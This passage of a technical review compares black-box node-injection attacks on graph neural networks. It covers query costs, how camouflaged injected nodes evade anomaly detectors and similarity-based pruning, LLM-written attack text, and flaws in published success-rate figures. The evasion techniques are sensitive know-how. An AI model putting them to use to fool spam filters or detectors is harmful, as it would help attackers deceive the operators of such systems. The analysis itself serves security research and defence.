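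The rates look a little higher than they should because they include targets that the victim had already assigned to the chosen class. The experiment tries every class for every target, so these make up one in seven cases on Cora, one in six on Citeseer and one in four on DBLP.

### TEANI, QUGIA and TIRBA

*Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) presents a later attack, TEANI. Like G²-SNIA, it adds one word at a time, but it counts any wrong class as a success. It stops as soon as the prediction flips, and it normally allows only as many words as an average paper contains. In two successful attacks that Zhao and Zhang examined, one fake paper needed five words and the other needed one. With a limit of ten words, TEANI still made a GCN misclassify more than 40% of targets on Cora.

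Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, do without a trained generator. Their attack, QUGIA, searches afresh for each injected node:

1. Link a new node to the target and to some of the target's neighbours.
2. Copy the target's attributes, then push $K$ randomly chosen ones to the far end of their range.
3. Query the victim model for the margins of the linked nodes.
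4. Swap some of the $K$ attributes for others, favouring those with a better record in earlier trials.
5. Keep the new version only if it lowers the margins, and return to step 4.

The search swaps many attributes at first and fewer later. If $K$ is 20 and the current swap rate is 0.3, it replaces six attributes and keeps fourteen. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing attacks on six data sets in an inductive setting, where the victim was trained without the test nodes. However, QUGIA injects many nodes to lower accuracy over the whole test set, so its results do not measure how often one injected node would make the victim misclassify one target. When a target has no neighbours in the test set, the method reduces to a single-node attack.

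TIRBA, from July 2026, again injects one node with one edge. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* reports that it had the highest misclassification rates against GCN, SGC, APPNP and GAT on four citation networks, with close to 94% on Pubmed. On Cora against SGC, the gradient-based PGD came second, ahead of the query-trained G²A2C. TIRBA's generator outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each word and penalises the sum, so its fake papers can have fractional word values unless the experiments round them afterwards. That would make TIRBA's task easier than G²A2C's, because G²A2C rounds its word values to 0 or 1.

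All five attacks need the victim's scores, but they differ in how often they need them.

| Attack | Aim | Attacker needs new scores after |
|---|---|---|
| G²A2C | any wrong class for one target | each edge |
| G²-SNIA | a chosen class for one target | each word |
| TEANI | any wrong class for one target | each word |
| QUGIA | as many errors as possible | each trial set of attributes |
| TIRBA | any wrong class for one target | each edge |

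### Were the comparisons with surrogate attacks fair?

Zhao and Zhang compare TEANI with G²A2C and with two attacks that use a surrogate, G-NIA and TDGIA. The table shows misclassification rates after each attack injects one node with one edge.

| Data set and victim | No attack | G-NIA | TDGIA | G²A2C | TEANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 18.4% | 24.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 59.7% |
| Cora, GAT | 16.1% | 22.1% | 28.3% | 33.4% | 58.0% |
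| Cora, APPNP | 15.0% | 24.2% | 29.1% | 36.4% | 39.5% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.7% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 64.2% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 27.5% | 35.3% | 52.1% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| Citeseer, APPNP | 24.3% | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.0% | 48.5% |

The order is the same in every row, with the query attacks ahead of the surrogate attacks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because all 18 figures for G-NIA, TDGIA and G²A2C are identical to those Ju and colleagues had published earlier for different victim models. Before any attack, Ju and colleagues' GCN misclassified 21.1% of Citeseer papers, while Zhao and Zhang's misclassified 28.7%. If one counts only the errors each attack added, TEANI's lead over G²A2C against the GCN on Citeseer shrinks from 14.8 points to 7.2.

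The earlier comparison has a similar problem. Ju and colleagues give error rates for a GCN on Citeseer, ogbn-products and Reddit without an attack, under AFGSM and under G-NIA. After rounding, all nine match the figures Tao and colleagues had reported for a GAT, even on Citeseer, where the two groups used different versions of the graph. The figures most likely come from the older paper and were measured on a GAT, although Ju and colleagues describe their results as averages over ten runs.

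Even if accurate, these figures don't support Ju and colleagues' explanation. If a mismatch in architecture had limited G-NIA, it should have done best against GCN victims, since its surrogate was a GCN. But on Citeseer it achieved 36.5% against a GCN, 35.3% against a GAT and 37.2% against APPNP.

The attackers' knowledge also differed. G-NIA and TDGIA had labels but no queries, while the query attacks had scores and needed no labels. The G²-SNIA experiment had the same imbalance, but its surrogate learned from the same training data as the victim, which is about the best position a surrogate attacker can have. G²-SNIA still won by 15 points against GCNII on Citeseer. Together with the white-box results, this is the best evidence that queries can remove the mismatch.

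None of these comparisons gives the surrogate attacker the same number of queries as the reinforcement-learning attacker, which it could use to extract a better surrogate or test several candidate nodes. They therefore show that queries help an attacker, but not that reinforcement learning is the best way to use them.

### What the queries cost

Neither Ju and colleagues nor Zhao and Zhang report how many queries their attacks used, but the number can be calculated for G²-SNIA. To surpass the best surrogate attack against a GCN on Citeseer, it needed 1,600 rounds of training with 4,096 steps each, and every step requires a new score. That is about 6.6 million queries for 1,000 targets and six classes, or roughly 1,100 for each pair of target and class. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* describes this as 21 complete attempts per pair and calls it minimal,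 which is true only in comparison with the very large number of possible profiles.

Whether an attacker can make this many queries depends on how he submits them. Some operators might return a score for any account and list of contacts that a user submits. The attacker could then submit invented neighbourhoods without touching the real network. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, however, 6.6 million queries would take about 18 years. Building a surrogate by extraction takes far fewer queries. About 2,000 were enough on Cora in the experiments of Zhao, Shen and colleagues.

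If the filter only scores accounts that exist, each query requires a change to the live network. The attacker adds a word to his fake profile and waits for the next classification to see the result. At one classification an hour, 1,100 steps take 46 days, by which time the operator may have retrained the model. After training, the generator can write a profile without further scores, so the time spent training it, as with G-NIA, is worthwhile only if the attacker has many targets.

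Queries also leave a record, whereas training a surrogate on public data does not. Hundreds of requests about the same account, each with a slightly different neighbour, would be easy to find in a log, although an attacker could spread them over many users.

Another simple countermeasure is for the operator to return only the predicted class. The attacker then loses the small rewards for each word or edge and learns nothing until a prediction flips. However, hiding the scores barely hindered extraction on Cora, so this countermeasure could push attackers back towards surrogates.

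PEANUT, from March 2026, requires no training but needs node embeddings, the lists of numbers a GNN uses internally to represent each node. Few operators have a reason to publish these. An attacker who computes them with their own model is using a surrogate again, with the same risk that it doesn't match the target.

A few queries may be most useful in combination with other information. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker with too few queries for reinforcement learning could use them to estimate the thresholds $\theta_j$. In single-node injection, the attacker could design ten different nodes on his surrogates and query the victim about each. He would need only one to work, and he could identify it even if the victim returned only labels.

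## Whether the injected node can be detected, and whether it could exist

An injected node that could fool the victim model is useless to the attacker if the operator removes it first. The G-NIA paper's evidence that its nodes blend in consists of t-SNE plots of four cases. t-SNE plots nodes with hundreds of attributes as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep similar nodes close together.

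Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. A two-dimensional map also discards most of the information in hundreds of attributes, so a node plotted among the others may still be unusual in ways that the map doesn't show. Detection software could find these differences because it isn't limited to two dimensions.

Some of the same researchers later tested detectability properly in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022). They applied five standard anomaly detectors, which look for nodes that differ from the majority and need no examples of attacks. On ogbn-products, the detectors caught an average of 98% of G-NIA's injected nodes. This time, the injected nodes were also visibly separate from the genuine ones in a t-SNE plot.

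The table gives the share of target nodes that the model misclassified after each detector removed the nodes it flagged, with ranges across the five detectors. CANA is a camouflage method from the same paper.

| Data set | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | 24.9–25.5% | 21.3–24.7% | 55.5–57.3% |
| Reddit | 9.2–9.3% | 8.2% | 45.2–50.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 29.9–30.3% | 28.5–30.4% | 32.9–35.0% |

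G-NIA's rate on ogbn-products was about 99% without detectors. With detectors, the model made slightly fewer mistakes under attack than on the clean graph, probably because the detectors removed genuine nodes from the clean graph, which had no injected ones.

CANA trains the attack against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the surroundings of injected nodes from those of genuine nodes. Training penalises the attack whenever the discriminator recognises an injected node, and a further term in the objective stops the injected nodes from all looking alike. This restores about half of G-NIA's success on ogbn-products and Reddit but hardly any on ogbn-arxiv.

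### Why injection is powerful without a defence

Chen and colleagues explain why injected nodes tend to stand out, starting from a comparison with graph modification. Their first theorem concerns a GNN without ReLUs, with fixed parameters and no defence. If both attackers play optimally, then for any modification budget there is an injection budget, no larger, with which

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_\theta(G'_{\text{inj}})\right) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_\theta(G'_{\text{mod}})\right)$$

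A lower attack loss means more damage. The theorem also assumes that the graph has no isolated nodes and that both budgets are small compared with the graph.

An injection attack might be able to do at least as much damage as a modification attack. Suppose a modification attack adds an edge between the spam account $t$ and a genuine account $g$. An injection attacker can instead open a new account linked to both and choose its attributes so that the prediction for $t$ changes by the same amount. The attacker can then adjust those attributes further to do more damage, whereas the attributes of $g$ are fixed.

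This construction gives the new node two edges, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who may add only one. The two budgets also count different things, as described earlier.

### Homophily and what the attack does to it

The freedom to choose attributes is also what gives the attack away. Chen and colleagues measure the homophily of node $u$ by comparing its attributes with those of its neighbours:

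$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\, X_j$$

Here $d_u$ is the degree of $u$, and sim is usually the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows of attributes point in the same direction, 0 when at right angles and −1 when opposite. The definition uses no labels, so an attacker or operator can calculate the value for any node.

For an injected node $v$ with a single edge to the target $t$, the sum has one term. The factor in front of $X_t$ doesn't affect its direction, so $h_v$ is the cosine similarity between the new node's attributes and the target's.

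Suppose each account has two continuous attributes, the first counting towards spam and the second towards genuine. The target's attributes are (2, 1), so its own margin is +1. As in the one-layer example, the new account's own margin must be below −2.12, and the attacker aims for −2.5.

| New account's attributes | Own margin | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.25, 1.25) | −2.5 | −0.32 |
| (0, 2.5) | −2.5 | 0.45 |
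| (3, 5.5) | −2.5 | 0.82 |

All three accounts flip the target. Gradient descent on the margin, starting from zero, produces the first one because it lowers one attribute and raises the other at the same rate. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for injected nodes built as above, the similarity between the injected node and its target never rises from one optimisation step to the next.

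The third account gets the same margin with much higher homophily because it has more of both attributes. The increases cancel out in the margin but make the account resemble the target. They also require larger values, which may fall outside the allowed range.

### Cutting links between dissimilar nodes

An operator can use this drop in similarity to defend the model. GNNGuard, an existing defence, reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version that skips some neighbours during message passing:

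$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W_k \cdot \rho\left(\left\{\mathbb{1}_{\text{con}}(u,v)\, h_v^{(k-1)} : v \in N(u) \cup \{u\}\right\}\right)\right)$$

The function $\rho$ pools the neighbours' numbers, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{con}}(u,v)$ is 1 if the two nodes are similar enough. Otherwise it is 0, and the model treats the link as absent. A cutoff of 0.5 would block the first two accounts in the table but not the third.

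The second theorem compares the two kinds of attack against such a defence and reverses the inequality, so that injection does at most as much damage as modification. It needs several further assumptions:

- The modification attack only adds edges, and the injection attack starts from a copy of it, built as described above.
- The attacker optimises the attributes by projected gradient descent (PGD) on a surrogate without ReLUs, which was trained on at least one node from each class.
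- All nodes of the same class have identical attributes.
- The defender cuts every edge whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity between connected nodes in the clean graph.

The third assumption is far from real data. With $C$ classes, it allows only two similarities between genuine nodes, 1 within a class and $-1/(C-1)$ between classes. If the clean graph has even one edge between classes, the defender's rule cuts all such edges, including any that a modification attack adds. Both attacks may then have no effect, a tie that the theorem allows.

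The running time of GNNGuard's published code grows with the square of the number of nodes, so Chen and colleagues wrote a faster version called EGNNGuard. On Cora, their best similarity-based defence had 85.7% accuracy without an attack and 83.4% under TDGIA.

### Adding homophily to the attack

An attacker who expects this defence can include homophily in his objective. Chen and colleagues call the result the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO):

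$$\min_{G'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')\right) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u$$

$V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage the attacker will give up for a more natural-looking connection. With one node and one edge, the second term is $\lambda$ times the cosine similarity between the new node and the target. In the two-attribute example, HAO would favour the third account.

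They tested HAO with several injection attacks on six data sets and against 38 defence models, in an inductive evasion setting. The table shows the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence in each case, a demanding test for the attacker. The attacks on Aminer, a citation network, and Reddit targeted chosen nodes, while the others targeted the whole test set. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph and uses only each node's own attributes.

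| Data set | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | Model without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |
| Aminer | 62.8% | 51.3% | 25.8% | 32.8% |
| Reddit | 94.1% | 92.2% | 78.2% | 70.7% |

On five of the six graphs, HAO lowered accuracy so far that the operator would have done better to ignore the links. The strongest defences, which include layer normalisation and adversarial training, kept accuracy much higher. The best of them reached 79.5% on Cora under TDGIA with HAO, down from 87.3% without an attack.

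HAO reduces the damage to an undefended GCN. Chen and colleagues call the reduction slight, though it grows with $\lambda$. Averaged over all the defence models, HAO helped the attacker, but by less than in the table. Adding it to TDGIA on Cora lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.2%.

HAO also protects an attack only against defences based on similarity between neighbours. In Tao and colleagues' camouflage experiments, adding HAO to G-NIA lowered the average detection rate on ogbn-products only from 98% to 91%. An injected node can resemble its target and still have a combination of attributes that no genuine product has.

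### The price of similarity when attributes are words

With discrete attributes, one can calculate how much a similarity requirement costs a single injected node. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, consider a target that uses $k$ words and a new node that may use $m$. The new node's cosine similarity with the target has to exceed $c$. If $a$ of its words also occur in the target and $b$ do not, the similarity is $a/\sqrt{k(a+b)}$. The largest possible number of words that differ from the target's is therefore

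$$b_{\max} = \max\left(\left\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \right\rfloor,\ 0\right)$$

In the earlier Citeseer example, the fake paper had 33 words, each of which lowered the fake paper's own margin by 0.1. Suppose the target paper also has 33 words and its own margin is +1, so that each word copied from it raises the fake paper's margin by about 0.03. The last column applies to a target with two neighbours on a one-layer GCN.

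| Required similarity | Words copied from the target | Other words | Own margin | Below −2.12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 | −3.30 | yes |
| 0.1 | 4 | 29 | −2.78 | yes |
| 0.2 | 7 | 26 | −2.39 | yes |
| 0.3 | 10 | 23 | −2.00 | no |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16 | −1.08 | no |

A low cutoff barely hinders the attacker, but a cutoff of 0.3 is enough to protect this target. An attacker could do slightly better by copying words that have little effect on the classification. The operator can't raise the cutoff freely, because genuine papers on the same subject may share only a few words, and the model would lose the links between them too.

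A longer fake paper gives the attacker more options under the same cutoff. Lei and colleagues found that gradient attacks could do much more damage to EGNNGuard with a higher word limit. But to lower EGNNGuard's accuracy by ten points on Cora or Citeseer, the attacks needed about as many vocabulary words per text as the wordiest genuine text contained, or more.

### JANUS and its measures of stealth

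Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, combine concealment with reinforcement learning on the victim model's outputs. Their generator creates a node and an edge, earns a reward when the victim's loss rises, and pays two kinds of penalty for looking unnatural. One comes from a discriminator that compares the changed part of the graph with genuine data. The other keeps the new node's attributes $x$ close to those of well-connected genuine nodes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ near the target:

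$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}} = \min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{j=1}^n \gamma_j \left\|x - x_j\right\|_2^2, \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \gamma_j = 1$$

Zhang and colleagues present this as optimal transport, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With one new node and these constraints, the optimal solution puts all the weight on the closest $x_j$. The penalty is then the squared distance to the nearest sampled node, apart from some smoothing that training adds.

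JANUS did best in all eight tests with one node and one edge against a two-layer GCN. The table shows misclassification rates for five of them.

| Data set | Attributes | No attack | G-NIA | G²A2C | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | discrete | 19.1% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer | discrete | 25.1% | 40.5% | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| Amazon Photo | discrete | 17.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 41.0% |
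| Pubmed | continuous | 21.9% | 68.1% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| ogbn-products | continuous | 23.2% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 98.6% |

Zhang and colleagues measured stealth on ogbn-products with two distances. The closest attribute distance (CAD) is the distance from an injected node to the most similar genuine node, and the smoothness score is the injected node's average distance to its neighbours. JANUS had the lowest values on both. Its low CAD is partly a result of its training, which uses the penalty above, a nearly identical quantity.

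A more independent test used Isolation Forest, one of the five detectors in the camouflage experiments. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random injected node as more suspicious than a random genuine one. The AUC was 0.90 on nodes from TDGIA with HAO, but only 0.48, no better than guessing, on JANUS's nodes. This is a strong result, but it comes from one detector and one data set with continuous attributes.

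Zhang and colleagues also conclude that stealth makes the attack more effective. When they removed both penalties, the rate on Citeseer fell from 66.9% to 43.2%, even without a defence. The generator could in principle have found the same nodes without the penalties, so they probably helped by keeping the search near realistic attributes, where good nodes were easier to find.

Zhang and colleagues used far more than one injected node in their tests against defences. With 2,099 injected nodes on ogbn-products, JANUS made a model with GNNGuard misclassify 93.2% of targets. Plain TDGIA reached 80.5% in the same test, but Tao and colleagues had measured 39.2% for TDGIA against GNNGuard with the same number of injected nodes. Zhang and colleagues allowed seven edges per node instead of three, which may explain part of the gap, but the rest is hard to explain.

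### Finding one node with one edge

The 98% detection rate for G-NIA was also measured on a mass injection. Tao and colleagues attacked 20% of the nodes at once and added one new node per target, so on ogbn-products about one node in six was fake. A limited search found no test of whether a lone injected node can be detected.

A defender has less evidence when the attacker adds only one node. The number of links gave away many injected papers in the KDD Cup contest, but it does not help here because a new account with one contact is ordinary. There is also no group of similar fake accounts to find. The defender can use only the node's attributes and its similarity to the target.

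The bigger problem is false alarms. If the AUC of 0.90 also held for a single node injected by TDGIA with HAO, the detector would, on average, rank 10% of genuine nodes as more suspicious than the injected one. That is about 1,050 of the 10,494 products in this graph, and an operator who inspected the most suspicious products first would have to clear all of them before reaching the fake. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine nodes would raise about 105 false alarms for one injected node.

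An evasion attack happens after training, so the operator can narrow the search to new accounts. If 50 accounts opened that day, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 would rank about five of them as more suspicious than the fake one. The operator could also remove each new account in turn, rerun the filter, and look first at those whose removal changes another account's label.

Cutting links avoids part of the problem because the operator doesn't have to decide who is an attacker. If he wrongly cuts a genuine link, the account loses one neighbour's information but stays on the network. If an attacker has only one edge, cutting it stops the injected account from influencing the target, and the prediction returns to what it was. An attacker with 20 accounts around the target may lose some of them and still change the prediction.

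A single injected node is thus harder to detect than many, but easier to neutralise. Whether the operator can neutralise it depends mostly on how similar the node is to its target, so G-NIA's original nodes would probably do badly against pruning. JANUS's nodes might do better, but its published defence tests don't show how a single node would fare.

### From attributes to a real text

All of the detection results so far assume that the attacker can set the new node's attributes directly. On a real network he writes a profile, and the operator's software turns it into numbers. If $\phi$ is the operator's text encoder and $s$ is the text, the attributes are

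$$x = \phi(s)$$

The attack has to find a text $s$, not just a row of numbers $x$, because many rows inside the allowed range don't correspond to any text.

An injected node's attributes can each fall within an allowed range even though no text could produce them together. For example, the language model GTR turns text into embeddings, which are vectors of continuous attributes, and all of its embeddings have length 1. Suppose an embedding has 768 entries and each must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. An attacker who sets every entry to whichever limit does more harm gets a vector of length about 2.8, which GTR could never produce. Even among vectors of length 1, only a small region corresponds to readable text.

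Word lists are easier, because an entry of 1 means only that the word occurs. But an attacker with a list of 33 words chosen to confuse a classifier still has to write a plausible abstract that contains them, without adding other vocabulary words that undo the effect. AFGSM limits which words may appear together, but this does little to make the list plausible because, as Lei and colleagues found, so many pairs of words already occur together somewhere in the graph.

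Some attributes don't depend on what a user writes. A spam filter might use an account's age, for example, and a spammer can't open an account that is already five years old.

### Three ways to write the text

Lei and colleagues tested three attacks that inject actual text into the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. They trained the victim models without the test nodes, and the attacker didn't know the models or the test labels. All three attacks inject many nodes to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

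The first, ITGIA, begins with an ordinary attack on the embeddings, then uses an inversion model to turn each embedding back into text. The inversion mostly failed. On Cora, the embedding of the recovered text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the intended embedding. Adding HAO raised the similarity to 0.67 by keeping the injected nodes closer to genuine text. The best attack on the embeddings lowered a GCN's accuracy from 87.2% to 31.1%, while the recovered texts, which were also incoherent, lowered it to about 66% at best.

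The second, VTGIA, uses the language model GPT-3.5 to write a harmful paper. One prompt is for text unlike that of the neighbouring papers, another for a paper on an unrelated subject such as sport, and a third for a paper that mixes several classes. The text was readable but the attack was weak, and accuracy on Cora never fell below 80.8%.

WTGIA, the third attack, was the most successful. It works with a bag of words, which records only whether each of 500 common words occurs:

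1. Use gradients from a surrogate model to choose which words the injected paper should contain.
2. Ask a language model to write a short text that contains those words.
3. Block other vocabulary words while the model is writing, if the attacker runs the model himself.
4. Check which required words are missing, ask for a correction, and keep the version that uses the most.

WTGIA lowered accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48% when its texts used as many words as an average paper. The same attack on the attributes alone lowered accuracy only slightly more. Raising the word limit soon stopped helping because the language model left out more of the required words. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack was strongest when the texts contained around 10% of the vocabulary.

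These experiments used two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Newer models would probably fit more of the required words into a readable text, so the limit may be higher now, but they would not help with the next problem.

### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

WTGIA chose words to suit a bag-of-words encoder, which the operator also used. A real attacker may not know which encoder the operator uses, so Lei and colleagues also tested each attack on the encoder it wasn't designed for. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora, with edges chosen by the same method in every case.

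| Attack | Designed for | Operator's encoder | No attack | After attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTGIA | Bag of words | Bag of words | 86.5% | 48.3% | 38.2 |
| WTGIA | Bag of words | GTR | 87.2% | 78.2% | 9.0 |
| ITGIA | GTR | GTR | 87.2% | 66.7% | 20.5 |
| ITGIA | GTR | Bag of words | 86.5% | 84.9% | 1.6 |

With the wrong encoder, WTGIA kept about a quarter of its effect and ITGIA kept less than a tenth. ITGIA did so badly because its garbled texts contain few of the 500 common words, so the new nodes' attribute rows are almost empty.

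This loss adds to the transfer problems described earlier. A surrogate with the wrong architecture still receives the same attributes as the victim, but one with the wrong encoder receives different inputs. G-NIA's near-perfect transfer on Reddit and ogbn-products assumes that the attacker controls the exact numbers the victim model receives, so it doesn't carry over to an attacker who can only write posts.

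The operator may also do without a GNN. Lei and colleagues had a large language model classify papers directly from their text and, optionally, that of their neighbours. On Cora, its accuracy was 78.6% with neighbours on the clean graph, 74.8% with neighbours under WTGIA, and 67.9% without neighbours. On Pubmed, accuracy was 89.8% with or without neighbours, so an operator in that case can ignore the links, and therefore any injected node, without losing accuracy.

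### Choosing text by similarity

ATAG-LLM, the attack in *Navigating the Black Box*, relies less on exact attributes. It prompts a language model to write several candidate texts for each new node, all on the network's general subject. The attack then picks the text least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours. A surrogate trained on a few labels helps identify those neighbours.

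The experiments used two networks of Amazon products and targeted only nodes that the victim model had classified correctly. The attacker added at least five new nodes per target, each with one edge. RandLLM is a baseline in which a language model writes random text on the general subject.

| Data set | Victim model | New nodes per target | RandLLM | ATAG-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History books | GCN | 5 | 25.6% | 25.1% |
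| History books | GCN | 20 | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| History books | EGNNGuard | 5 | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| Fitness products | GCN | 5 | 32.9% | 73.2% |
| Fitness products | GCN | 20 | 42.3% | 91.1% |
| Fitness products | EGNNGuard | 5 | 49.6% | 78.9% |

Choosing the text carefully more than doubles the success rate against a GCN on fitness products, whose texts are short titles. On history books, it makes no difference against the GCN and only a small difference against EGNNGuard. When the attacker could link the five new nodes to nodes near a fitness product but not to the product itself, the success rate against the GCN fell from 73.2% to 32.1%.

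EGNNGuard was easier to fool than the GCN, even though it cuts links between dissimilar nodes and ATAG-LLM looks for dissimilar text. The experiments encode the texts with BERT, an older language model that may give any two product descriptions fairly similar embeddings. If so, even the least similar candidate could pass the cutoff. The paper names no other encoder, so these rates don't show what happens when the attacker guesses the encoder wrongly.

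### Copying a text that already exists

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) avoids the gap between attributes and text by picking a class for each new node and copying the attributes of an existing node from that class. It searches for good combinations of class and edges by repeatedly recombining the best candidates, guided by the victim model's scores and by how central the new node would be in the graph.

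GraphTextack, by Ma and colleagues, attacks GNNs whose node attributes come from large language models. With an injection budget of 5%, it lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 62.0% on Cora and from 83.5% to 69.1% on ogbn-products. However, it is a poisoning attack that aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph, so these results provide little evidence about how often a single node injected after training would change the prediction for a chosen target.

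Copying is still useful for single-node injection. If a spammer copies a genuine user's profile, any encoder the operator uses will give the copy the attributes of a genuine profile. The copy's CAD would be zero, the best possible score, but a simple search for duplicates would find it.

Copying also limits how extreme the new node can be, since no existing text was written to mislead the classifier. In the G-NIA transfer tests, randomly copied papers raised the misclassification rate on Citeseer by only about three percentage points. A spammer could do better by copying the most one-sided profile he can find, but its attributes would still be far weaker than the ones G-NIA generates.

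## How success is measured and what the numbers support

An attack's published success rate depends on how the researchers counted errors, chose targets, trained the victim model and preprocessed the graph. Some of these choices change the rate by more than 20 percentage points.

### Errors the model made before the attack

The misclassification rates that Tao and colleagues report include nodes the victim model already got wrong on the clean graph. Let $e$ be the error rate without an attack, $s$ the share of correct predictions that the attack turns into errors, and $a$ the share of earlier errors that remain errors. The misclassification rate is then

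$$M = (1-e)\,s + e\,a$$

On Citeseer, APPNP had an error rate of 19.91% without an attack and 28.91% with nodes that G-NIA generated using a GCN. The attack flipped 11.2% of the correct predictions if every earlier error remained, and 36.1% if it corrected them all. The actual rate is probably close to the lower figure, but it can't be determined from $M$ and $e$ alone, because injected nodes sometimes correct errors. When Tao and colleagues attacked groups of three Citeseer papers, adding a node with random edges and a random paper's attributes lowered a GCN's misclassification rate from 19.70% to 16.49%.

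This way of counting can also make an ineffective attack look moderately successful. NIPA, an older injection attack that Tao and colleagues reimplemented for comparison, had a misclassification rate of 21.09% against a GAT on Citeseer, the same as the rate without an attack. The problem matters much less for rates near 100%, such as G-NIA's on Reddit.

Researchers can avoid the problem by attacking only nodes that the victim model classified correctly, so that every error is new.

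### Ngo and colleagues' benchmark

Ngo and colleagues count errors this way in their May 2026 benchmark. It comprises over 453,000 experiments, each of which trained one model. About 78% of the experiments were for choosing the models' settings, and the rest were for testing attacks.

The researchers tested six published attacks (Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack) and their own simple baseline, L¹D-RND, which needs no surrogate model. The baseline chooses at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To remove one, it disconnects the target from a neighbour chosen from a sample, favouring neighbours with the largest attribute values in and around them.

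For each trained victim model, Ngo and colleagues attacked 50 correctly classified nodes: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the highest margins, ten with the lowest, and ten chosen at random. They repeated this three times on each of five random data splits. The table shows the share of targets misclassified in the evasion setting after one edge change.

| Data set | Victim model | L¹D-RND | Six published attacks |
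|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 13.2% | 26.3–32.1% |
| Cora | GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.7–8.4% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 15.2% | 23.5–34.5% |
| Citeseer | GNNGuard | 4.7% | 3.1–4.7% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 10.9% | 29.6–35.9% |
| Pubmed | GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.5–4.3% |

The six published attacks clearly beat the baseline, L¹D-RND, against an undefended GCN, but they lose almost all of that advantage against GNNGuard. With GNNGuard in place, the best of them fooled 63 of 750 targets on Cora, compared with 47 for L¹D-RND, and on Pubmed L¹D-RND beat all six.

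These results are only indirect evidence about injection, because the benchmark edits edges between existing nodes. The target's new neighbour is therefore a real paper with its original words. An attacker who injects a node also chooses its words, which probably explains much of the gap between these rates on Citeseer and G-NIA's 85.55%.

### Easy and hard targets

Most earlier studies copied Nettack's method of selecting targets, which uses classification margins but not each node's number of links. Ngo and colleagues show how much this matters by reporting misclassification rates for nodes with different numbers of links, averaged across Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD attacks on four undefended GNNs. The results table gives no edge budget, so the trend is more useful than the exact rates.

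| Target's links | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

These attacks would have a success rate of 86% if tested on equal numbers of Cora papers with one and two links, but 46% if tested on equal numbers with five and ten links.

Attacks that change attributes are somewhat closer to injection than attacks that change edges, and they show the same pattern. They succeeded against 94.85% of targets with few links but only 11.92% of those with many.

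Ngo and colleagues' main benchmark deliberately includes both well-connected and poorly connected nodes as targets. When they selected targets without considering the number of links, Nettack's success rate against a GCN on Pubmed with one edge change was about 57.7%, compared with 33.7% in the main benchmark. Averaged over all attacks, models and budgets, the benchmark's selection method lowered the success rate by 9.8 points.

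The benchmark overrepresents well-connected nodes, so its average success rate doesn't measure the risk to a typical node. On Cora, the ten best-connected targets are 20% of the targets but only about 0.5% of the test nodes. If most accounts in a network have only a few contacts, the average probably understates how often an attack on a random account would succeed. Separate rates for accounts with few, some and many contacts would be more useful to an operator, who could weight them to match their own network.

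### Tuned models and repeated splits

An operator normally tries several settings for a model and keeps those that do best on held-out data. Many attack papers use fixed settings instead. Tao and colleagues, for example, took the settings for their GCN, GAT and APPNP from the papers that introduced those models.

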